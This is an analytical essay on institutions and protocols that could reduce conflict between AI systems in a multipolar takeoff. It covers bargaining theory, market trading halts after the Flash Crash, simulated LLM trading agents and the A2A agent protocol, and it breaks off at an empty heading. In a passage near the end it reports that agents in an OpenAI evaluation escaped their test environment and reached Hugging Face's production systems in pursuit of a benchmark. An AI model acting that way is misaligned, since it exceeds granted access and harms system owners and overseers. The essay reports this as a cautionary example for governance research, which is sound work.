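# Institutions and Protocols for Reducing Conflict Between AI Systems in a Slow, Multipolar Takeoff

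## Why AI systems might fight, and why the pace of AI progress matters

Some researchers in AI safety and governance study conflict between powerful AI systems with different owners. Such systems might threaten, sabotage or retaliate against each other, or draw their owners into a war. This problem differs from alignment, the more familiar problem of getting one AI system to do what its owner wants. Two systems can each serve their owners faithfully and still fight, just as two loyal generals can. Researchers on this topic borrow heavily from economics and international relations, where scholars have long asked why people and states fight when fighting does both sides so much harm.

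*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts weeks or months. In a *multipolar* takeoff, several AI systems, or several states and companies equipped with AI, have comparable strength, and none can dominate the rest. The *principal* of an AI agent is the person, company or state it acts for. *Conflict* is an outcome, such as a war or the carrying out of a threat, that destroys value when a settlement all parties would have preferred was available. *Human mediation* means that people approve, relay or can stop what AI systems do to each other. For example, a bank has human mediation if its staff confirm every large trade a program proposes, but mostly lacks it if its programs trade in milliseconds.

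A *lever* is something people can change now to make later conflict less likely or less harmful. *Institutional levers* lie outside the AI system: laws, standards, treaties, market rules and communication channels. *Disposition work* is technical work on how the system itself tends to bargain, threaten, retaliate or concede.

One testable claim is that institutional measures help while humans mediate, because laws and hotlines work through people, and that the systems' dispositions matter more once humans no longer mediate. A slow takeoff would probably keep humans mediating for longer, so if the claim is right, institutional work should take priority in a slow takeoff and work on dispositions in a fast one.

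### Where the research comes from

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out the problem in roughly its present form. "Transformative" AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of the agenda is technical, but its discussion of strategy raises the questions that matter most for institutions. These are which distribution of power among AI-equipped actors carries the least risk of catastrophe, and whether capabilities will grow gradually or in jumps, which would make a single dominant actor more likely. The agenda leaves open whether a single dominant actor would be safer. Such an actor would have nobody left to fight after its victory, but scholars of international relations have never agreed on which balance of power is safest. A separate part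 deals with humans in the loop, partly because people working with AI tools may follow rules of thumb that game theory describes badly.

Five years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divided the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but get in each other's way. In the report's demonstration, two language models, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict covers any case in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none, so it includes overfishing a shared lake as well as war. The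 definition given above covers only the destructive end of that category. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation. For example, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

### The puzzle of costly fights

Both documents draw on the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that because fighting uses up resources, some division of the stakes would have left both sides better off than the fight did. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from finding that division or sticking to it. He argued that most accounts fail to do this, because it isn't enough to point out that each side hoped to gain or that there was no world government to stop them.

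Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and a fight would cost each side 15. Fighting is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. A will accept any share of at least 45 and B any share of at least 25, so both do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 45 and 75. The width of this bargaining range, 30, is the sum of the two costs, because the sides can divide what they save by not fighting. In Fearon's notation, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs, as fractions of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like.

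Now suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. A holds out for 65 and B for 55. These demands add up to 120, so no deal can satisfy both. With milder optimism, such as estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, they would demand 55 and 35, which leaves a range of 10. The range disappears only when the two estimates add up to more than 1.3, because they then exceed 1 by more than the combined costs.

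Fearon argues that disagreement about who would win itself needs explaining. Rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate, so each side must know something the other does not, and both could gain by pooling what they know. But each has an incentive to lie. A side that can win concessions by looking strong will claim to be strong whether it is or not, so its opponent learns nothing from the claim. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had the better intelligence service and knew how far their army had improved. They could not just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. To give a believable warning, a side has to do something a bluffer would not dare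 to do, such as mobilising troops, which itself makes war more likely.

Parties that agree on the odds may still fight if they cannot bind themselves to keep the peace. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the numerical example above, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 40 to B. Some splits are still better for both than open war, but no split of 100 gives A at least 65 and B at least 40, so at least one of them has a reason to break any agreement. A cyberattack that could disable a rival's AI systems in a single strike would create this kind of situation.

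Fearon allowed for one more explanation, stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but he gave it little weight because the sides can pay each other, link the dispute to other disputes, or draw lots. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that because fighting is costly, a bargaining range exists even for a throne. Both sides would do better with a lottery weighted by each side's chance of victory than with a war. But the loser of the lottery may prefer fighting to accepting the result, so the underlying problem is again the inability to commit.

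Powell also thought that explanations of war relied too much on private information. In long civil wars, the two sides know each other's strength and tactics well after a few years, yet they keep fighting. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and deciding not to grant it. Making AI systems transparent to one another may therefore not be enough to keep the peace between them.

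### Clashing commitments and a taste for conflict

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's account and adds two causes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability or better at most tasks.) One is miscoordination, by which Clifton mainly means incompatible commitments between parties with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the same word for failures between parties that share goals. In the earlier example, the two sides agree on the odds. If each commits to accept nothing below 70 before it knows what the other has done, their demands add up to 140, more than the 100 at stake, and they fight even though neither is mistaken about the other's strength. B's demand is greedy, because it leaves A with 30 when A could expect 45 from fighting. But moderate demands can also clash. If A had committed to 70 and B to 50, an uncommitted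 opponent would have accepted either demand, but together they add up to 120.

AI systems may commit early because the first to commit often wins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. An AI system that weighs only the consequences of its actions has the same motive to commit before its rivals do, and therefore before it has thought the matter through. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Whether capable systems would fall into this trap is debatable. Clifton's list of candidate remedies includes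 a rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If an agent thinks 5 out of 10 is a fair share and the other side demands 6, the agent agrees with a probability just under 5/6, so that the other side gains no more on average by demanding 6 than by demanding 5. The drawback is that both sides get nothing in about one such encounter in six.

Clifton also adds conflict-prone preferences. Suppose each side values a unit of its own at 1 and a unit held by the other at −0.5. A's minimum then rises from 45 to 55 and B's from 25 to 35, so the bargaining range shrinks from 30 to 10. If spite is as strong as self-interest, the range disappears. That case is an exception to the definition of conflict given at the start, because there is no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely. Milder spite is easier to imagine, since a developer who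 keeps whichever agents score best *relative to their opponents* rewards harming a rival as well as playing well. Mild spite would not start a fight by itself, but it narrows the bargaining range, which makes the errors and false claims described earlier more likely to prevent a settlement.

### What a faster or slower takeoff changes

A state that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still can. In Fearon's analysis, it may do so because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. Powell found that preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory share one mechanism: "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war."

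A longer version of the example shows why the word "rapid" matters. Suppose the prize yields 100 every year, each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, and a fight settles ownership permanently. The whole stream is worth 1,000, so B can expect 400 − 15 = 385 from fighting now. Now suppose A's AI programme will raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 within a year. From then on, B can insist on no more than it would then expect from fighting, 200 − 15 = 185, which is worth 166.5 today. To keep B from attacking now, A would have to hand over the difference, 385 − 166.5 = 218.5, this year, but the prize yields only 100. A would be willing to promise B more in later years, but nothing would make it keep that promise.

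If the same rise takes three years, passing through 0.66 and 0.73, B needs 92.5 in the first year, 95.5 in the second and 88.5 in the third. These concessions are nearly the whole yield each year, but A can make them, and B never does better by attacking. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to rivalry over AI and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant and comes mostly from commitment problems.

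A slow takeoff is therefore safer in this respect, but it may not be in others. If sudden jumps favour a single winner, as the 2020 agenda suggests they might, then gradual progress leaves more competitors. AI systems could in principle overcome mistrust better than people do. One system could let a rival inspect a copy of it, or two systems could jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. But Clifton warns that early in a slow multipolar takeoff, systems able to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before systems able to cooperate in these ways. Even where a more transparent design is possible, building it may take time that a competitor does not think it can spare. Until then AI systems might be little better than humans at keeping the peace, and a slower takeoff presumably lengthens this period.

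Slow progress does not guarantee human mediation either. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. Bargaining gives owners another reason to remove the human, because a threat is more believable when nobody can call it off. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one, and it deterred because it left so little opportunity to reconsider. An owner who wants rivals to believe an AI agent's threats has a similar reason to give up the power to stop it. People might therefore leave the loop even in a clearly slow takeoff, and the claim under test would then fail at its first step.

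### Which levers reach which cause

Crisis channels and monitoring address the problem of private information. A hotline lets one government ask another what its systems are doing, and monitoring lets it check the answer. If Fearon is right that governments can't rely on each other's bare assertions, monitoring is more useful than a hotline.

Liability and enforceable contracts address the inability to commit by penalizing broken promises. They need a court with power over both sides, which usually exists for two companies but not for two nuclear-armed states.

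Common standards can make agents less likely to commit to incompatible demands by accident. For example, a standard could require every agent to state its demands in the same form, or to wait for a fixed period before a commitment becomes binding. Standards can help in this way only if they are in place before agents make their commitments.

Preferences such as spite need to be addressed in training, because outside rules can penalize spiteful actions but don't remove the spite itself. Training may also make threats less harmful, for instance through surrogate goals, which give a threatener a harmless target in place of what the AI system really values. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out the conditions under which this kind of technical work is worth doing. Automatic halts don't remove any cause of conflict,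 but they give people time to use the other measures.

Some measures can also make things worse. Making an AI agent's promises more credible is likely to make its threats more credible too, and Clifton warns that partially improving the ability to commit could increase the total losses from conflict. A contract system for AI agents would have to enforce bargains without enforcing extortion, as most legal systems try to do for people.

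Levers as different as a treaty and a training method can be compared on two measures. *Adoption time* is the time from proposing a lever to having it in force, and *response time* is the time it needs to act once an incident has begun. The pace of AI progress mainly limits how long adoption can take. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is useless in a takeoff that lasts two. Response time has to be short enough to keep up with interactions between AI agents, which can be very fast even in the slowest takeoff. For example, a hotline that brings an answer within the hour cannot interrupt an exchange that two programs complete in a second.

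Disposition work also has an adoption time, since somebody has to find a method that works and the developers of rival systems have to use it. But its response time is close to zero, because a disposition is already in place when an incident begins. That is a strong argument for disposition work under fast takeoff, and it applies equally to fast incidents under slow takeoff. Institutional levers can respond as quickly only where engineers have built them into the infrastructure through which the agents act, as stock exchanges have done with automatic trading halts.

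## Trading halts after the 2010 Flash Crash

Financial markets probably have the longest record of rules for automated agents that interact faster than people can follow. Trading programs owned by rival firms react to one another within milliseconds, and their reactions have occasionally combined to cause a collapse that none of the owners wanted. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. Nobody was threatening or bargaining, so the crash wasn't a conflict in the sense defined earlier, but the exchanges faced a problem that would also face anyone trying to halt a clash between AI systems. They had to interrupt a chain of reactions before a person had understood it.

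### The crash and the five-second pause

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length from a joint report on the crash by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The trouble began at 2:32 p.m. New York time in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The market was already volatile and buyers were growing scarce when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The program was set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

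High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold few contracts for long, bought some of the first contracts. They soon resold them, often to each other. Each trade added to the volume, so the selling program sold faster. With a 9% target, it would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000. If they passed the same contracts back and forth until the minute's volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700 in the next, although no new buyer had appeared.

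By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. In the final moments, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010) described this drop in Senate testimony for the CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades.

During the 2010 Flash Crash, the fall in E-mini futures set off a CME safeguard called Stop Logic, which prevents a cascade of orders from carrying the price beyond a fixed range. For the E-mini, that range was then 6 points in either direction. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. An auction then set a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m., prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The timing suggests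 that the pause ended the fall, though a single episode can't prove it.

Shares trade on many exchanges, and disorder in share trading continued after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Many people blamed high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade over four days. They identified the 16 accounts that traded most often while keeping their holdings small, which together did about a third of all trading before the day of the crash. Over the four days, these accounts never held more than roughly 4,000 contracts combined, so they were never likely to absorb a sale of 75,000. During the fall, their holdings moved with the price second by second, much as they had on the three previous days, while slower intermediaries changed their behaviour.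 Shortly before the pause, however, the fast traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further as they sold.

High-frequency traders probably didn't start the crash, but they seem to have worsened its last moments. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. But the regulators' explanation, a very large sale into a thin market, fits the data without his orders. This result is uncomfortable for anyone writing rules for automated agents, because the crash could happen without any malfunction or any change in how the fastest programs traded.

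### Price bands, market-wide halts and limits on brokers

American exchanges already had market-wide trading halts, which they had agreed on with the SEC after the crash of October 1987. The argument for them, according to *Critical Market Crashes*, was that they would give brokers time to contact clients and get new instructions or more money. The halts required a fall of at least 10%, so they were not triggered on 6 May 2010.

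In June 2010 the SEC approved trading halts for individual shares on a trial basis, and on 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, it approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which exchanges began to apply in April 2013. Trades in a large company's shares must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If a program's huge sell order pushes the price down to $38, buyers have 15 seconds to buy the shares offered at that price. If they don't, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

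The band moves with the average, so it catches sudden falls but can miss slower ones. A share that loses 40 cents a minute for ten minutes drops 10%, from $40 to $36. Its five-minute average is then $37 and the bottom of the band is $35.15, so the fall has triggered nothing.

The SEC also approved new thresholds for the market-wide halts. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20% at any time stops trading for the rest of the day.

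The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach an exchange.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

The rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an abandoned function, and on that server the marker still did. The function split a customer's order into small pieces and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete. Programmers had moved the counter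 in 2005 without retesting the function, so it kept sending pieces after the order was complete. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and bets of $3.15 billion against other shares.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but the limit wasn't linked to the system that sent orders. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too.

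Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Senior staff had seen the positions growing from the opening of the market, so the firm had human oversight throughout. Its order system had no way to stop itself, although one of the firm's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

### The halts in August 2015 and March 2020

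Price bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most such products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. One fund of low-volatility shares was open for less than two minutes between 9:30 and 10:00. Exchanges paused trading in it five times, and after three of the reopenings, trading lasted 15 seconds.

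Other safeguards caused part of the trouble. Nearly half of the shares that the funds held did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders had no current prices to value the funds with. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares also swung violently. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading as those willing to take the other side withdrew. Repeated five-minute pauses evidently did little to bring them back.

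In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, triggering the first-level market-wide halt each time. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so three of the four closes were below the level that had triggered the halt. It never reached the 13% threshold. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Unlike the Flash Crash, this fall had a real cause that a pause could not remove, so a halt could at most give people time to take in the news.

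### The rush before a halt

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, much as each of Fearon's gunslingers has a reason to shoot first. Suppose trading will stop when the market falls 7%, and it is already down 6%. A halt could lock in anyone who needs cash that day, so they sell at once, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market hit the first threshold, reopened and hit the second within minutes. China suspended the system that week. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so trading had little room to settle after the first halt.

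For single shares the evidence is mixed. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that sell offers grew the longer a share remained hard to trade, and took this as support for the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found instead that traders calmed down just before shares hit their limits, more so before lower limits than upper ones. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports a magnet effect in Korean shares but a reversal in American Treasury bond futures.

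The objection is probably more serious for market-wide halts, because a trader locked out of one share can still raise money by selling another. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) is consistent with this. In its simulations, price limits and halts were about equally good at containing a fall in a single share caused by erroneous orders, but it cites earlier work in which traders hurried to sell as an index approached the level that would trigger a halt.

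### AI trading agents and the same halts

Trading agents built on language models are much slower than the programs of 2010, so existing halts may miss them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation. Two models always sold and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. They then put agents that behaved like these models in a simulated market, each deciding once every four minutes. With 400 agents, the fake headline made the price fall by at least 5% in every run.

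Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 such runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, much as in the $40 example. A simpler rule in the agents' own trading software froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the language model. This cut the average deepest fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%, but it also caused false alarms, at a rate of 2.4 per calm hour with one model's agents. None of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model.

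The effect of an automatic rule also depends on what it does once triggered. When the agents had stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once it has lost 3%, the price collapsed by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. A limit that only stopped the losing agent from trading did not cause these collapses.

Faster models didn't help either. In a separate test, with a crash the agents didn't start, 400 agents deepened a 9.2% fall to 17.3% when they decided every four minutes and to 35.9% when they decided every minute. With the automatic freeze and the trading limit in place, the fall stayed at 9.2%.

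These figures come from a thin simulated market in which the agents act on the same schedule. When each agent acted at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. The models' instructions, as Wang and Saxena describe them, also didn't mention a coming halt, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI agents would rush to trade before one. They might well, since a program can calculate exactly how close the market is to triggering a halt.

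Another way to intervene is to change how the agents themselves tend to trade. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model agents in a simulated market chase rising prices and produce bubbles much as human investors do, and that changing the agents' instructions changes this behavior.

### Rules that people write and machines trigger

The CME's five-second pause was useful even though people had no time to step in. It began automatically at 2:45:28, and nobody could have diagnosed the problem by 2:45:33. People had chosen the price range, the length of the pause and the way to reopen beforehand. An institutional lever like this can keep working after people can no longer mediate in real time, provided that its trigger is automatic. Knight's $2 million limit was also set in advance, but it failed because a person had to notice the breach and act on it.

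People still have to revise such rules, so the pace of AI progress matters. Price bands arrived almost three years after the Flash Crash, and the exchanges changed their reopening procedures again after August 2015. A fast takeoff would leave time for few such corrections. It could also produce agents that a threshold no longer fits, as happened in the simulations when the threshold relied on a five-minute average and the selling lasted four minutes. For automatic levers, the claim under test should therefore cover only design and repair, since these levers operate without waiting for people.

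Halts are unusually easy to install in markets. Every E-mini trade passes through one exchange, which can stop all of them at once, and the American share exchanges answer to a single regulator that can impose a common pause. Two rival states have no shared exchange that could halt both sides' cyber agents. A government that halted its own agents would have to trust its rival to do the same, which brings back the commitment problem. Crisis channels between states still work only if someone answers.

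An automatic halt also needs a measurable trigger. Share prices are public and change from moment to moment, but an AI system preparing to carry out a threat may give no comparable signal until it acts. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage from a crash, as they did after the Flash Crash by cancelling the trades made at prices 60% or more away from those before the plunge. An attack on a power grid can't be reversed this way. Automatic halts are therefore most promising where companies' AI agents deal through a shared marketplace or payment network, whose operator can freeze every account and reverse transactions.

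## The Agent2Agent protocol and standards for agents that deal with each other

AI agents from different companies need a common way to find each other, request work and deliver it before they can trade in a shared marketplace. The most prominent candidate is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Google designed it for business software, not to reduce conflict. But if agents with different owners deal with each other mostly through one protocol, their disputes will depend partly on what they can prove, promise or undo through it.

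A2A connects agents that cannot see each other's tools, memory or plans. Companies often use it alongside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database.

### How one agent hires another

Suppose a furniture shop's agent has to get 40 boxes from Hamburg to Lyon by Friday and turns to a haulage company's agent. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange would go roughly like this:

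1. The shop's agent downloads the haulier's *Agent Card*, a file that usually sits at a fixed address on the company's website. The card names the agent and its provider and lists its skills, often with sample requests. It also tells callers where to send requests and how to log in.
2. The shop's agent obtains login credentials. This happens outside A2A, often because the haulier has already registered the shop as a customer. The agent attaches the credentials to every request, and the haulier's system must check them each time.
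3. The shop's agent sends a *Message* describing the job, usually in ordinary prose. The haulier's agent can answer a simple question directly. For longer work it opens a *Task*, gives it an identifier and reports its state, first "submitted" and then "working".
4. If the haulier's agent lacks information, it changes the state to "input required" and asks, for example, whether any of the boxes contain batteries. The shop's agent replies under the same identifier, either on its own or after asking an employee.
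5. If the next step needs permission, the state changes to "authorization required". The haulier's agent might want to book a €900 express slot at the shop's expense. The shop's agent can put this to a person. If it is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up, so a chain of paused tasks can lead to the human at the top.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task normally delivers an *Artifact*, in this case the booking confirmation. A task that has ended accepts no further messages.

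People can therefore step in at two points, but the protocol doesn't require them to. The shop's agent may pass a request for authorization to "another human, agent, or service". To save time, a company could let a second AI agent approve everything the first one requests, and the exchange would still comply with A2A.

### Who runs the protocol and who uses it

In June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and the project finalised version 1.0, its first stable version, on 12 March 2026.

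On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, and that its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gave the same figure in August and listed systems already in use. For example, the built-in assistant on Huawei's phones uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat so that phone assistants can start messages and calls. These figures cover only supporters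 and products, so they don't show how often one company's agent delegates tasks to another's.

Huawei, a Chinese phone maker, has adopted A2A even though the protocol came from Google and the American government has restricted the company's access to American technology for years. Rivalry between the two countries didn't prevent this. The foundation also advertises that A2A lets agents delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", so less human mediation is part of the protocol's appeal in routine business.

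### What agents would need in a dispute

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask what should exist outside AI agents to make their dealings safer. They compare training an agent to behave well to training drivers, and shared protocols to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They want this infrastructure to attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

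"Infrastructure for AI Agents" proposes nine kinds of infrastructure and offers some guidance on which should come first, but leaves the question open. Communication protocols and commitment devices matter most for cooperation problems between agents, but a protocol helps only if both sides use it. Ways to oversee an agent or undo its actions mainly address misuse and malfunction, and they are useful to a company even if no other company adopts them.

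| What an agent might need to do | A2A version 1.0 | Related proposal from Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prove whom it acts for | Partly provided | Identity binding |
| Show the limits of its authority | Left to extensions and outside systems | Certification, agent IDs |
| Make a binding commitment | Omitted | Commitment devices |
| Cancel an action | Provided, but may fail | Oversight layers |
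| Reverse an action | Omitted | Rollbacks |
| Bring a dispute to a person | Provided before an action, omitted afterwards | Oversight layers, incident reporting |

The haulier's card names the company that provides the agent, and the company can choose to sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. As Ghumare points out, it doesn't show whether that key belongs to a company worth dealing with. The shop's agent proves its identity by logging in, but the login may identify only the shop's software and not the employee or customer behind the request.

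AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, offers its own identity service. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a company usually has to register each of its agents separately with each partner, so five agents and ten partners would require fifty registrations. A draft internet standard would let an agent identify itself by a web address its owner controls, without registering in advance.

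A2A has even fewer ways to show the limits of an agent's authority. A card can list the permissions a caller needs for each skill, but a request has no field that names the action the caller wants, so the recipient has to infer it from the prose. When a person approves a paused request, the protocol doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The current draft does forbid agents from treating the pause itself as permission. If the shop's manager approves one €900 booking, some other system has to specify that the approval doesn't cover the return journey.

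AGNTCY argues that permissions should belong to a task, not to an agent, and cites an OpenAI security evaluation. Agents that were supposed to solve a benchmark found an unknown software flaw, escaped from their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help them solve it. The example only partly supports the argument, because an agent that exploits a flaw isn't relying on permission. Narrower permissions wouldn't have closed the flaw, though they would reduce what an agent can do legitimately and might limit the damage after a break-in.

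A2A has no binding commitments. The specification defines eleven operations, such as sending a message or listing tasks, and none of them records a promise or takes a deposit. Even accepting a task doesn't commit an agent to finishing it. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, an agent may reject a task at the start, or later if it determines that it "can't or won't proceed". The two companies can still sign an ordinary contract, but A2A doesn't supply one to agents that have just met through their cards. It also doesn't make incompatible demands less likely, since agents state their demands in free prose, with no common format or waiting period.

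The shop's agent can ask to cancel a task that is still running. The haulier's system will try, but the specification doesn't guarantee success, and the shop's agent can't look inside the haulier's agent to check that it has stopped. The protocol has no operation for reversing finished work. If the haulier's agent has already paid for the express slot, the two companies have to sort out the refund themselves. After the Flash Crash, by contrast, the exchanges could cancel the most distorted trades.

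The pauses for input and authorization bring in a person before an action, which may prevent some disputes, but they help little afterwards. Only the agent doing the work can pause the task, and the shop can't reopen a task that has ended. The shop can start a new task to complain about a wrong booking, but the same agent will probably handle the complaint, and the protocol names no third party to appeal to.

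### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how an agent could prove its authority. The Linux Foundation describes AP2's mandates as a way to capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented to a purchase, and reports that more than 60 organisations in payments and finance support the protocol. Google Cloud and PayPal are using AP2 with A2A. A customer's agent and a shop's agent discuss the goods over A2A, while AP2 handles permission to pay.

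Suppose a customer signs a mandate for one pair of shoes at up to $120. The shop's agent can check the signature before it ships anything. If the customer's agent tries to buy a $200 pair, the shop can see that the customer never agreed to it. The signed mandate makes it much harder for an agent to claim authority it doesn't have, and both sides can refer to it if they disagree later.

Proof of authority could also make some conflicts more likely. In the earlier example of clashing commitments, A held out for 70 of a prize worth 100 and B for 50. If each side's agent carries a signed mandate forbidding it to accept less, each can prove that it isn't authorized to concede, and the agents can't settle.

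One remedy is to let agents ask their owners for wider mandates, and A2A's "authorization required" state could carry that request. But a mandate gives an owner little bargaining power if the owner will readily widen it, so hard bargainers will want mandates that are difficult to change. This is a version of Clifton's warning that better ways to make promises also make threats more credible. Rigid mandates are probably harmless in shopping, because the customer can go to another shop. They are more dangerous when neither party can walk away.

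### The American standards initiative

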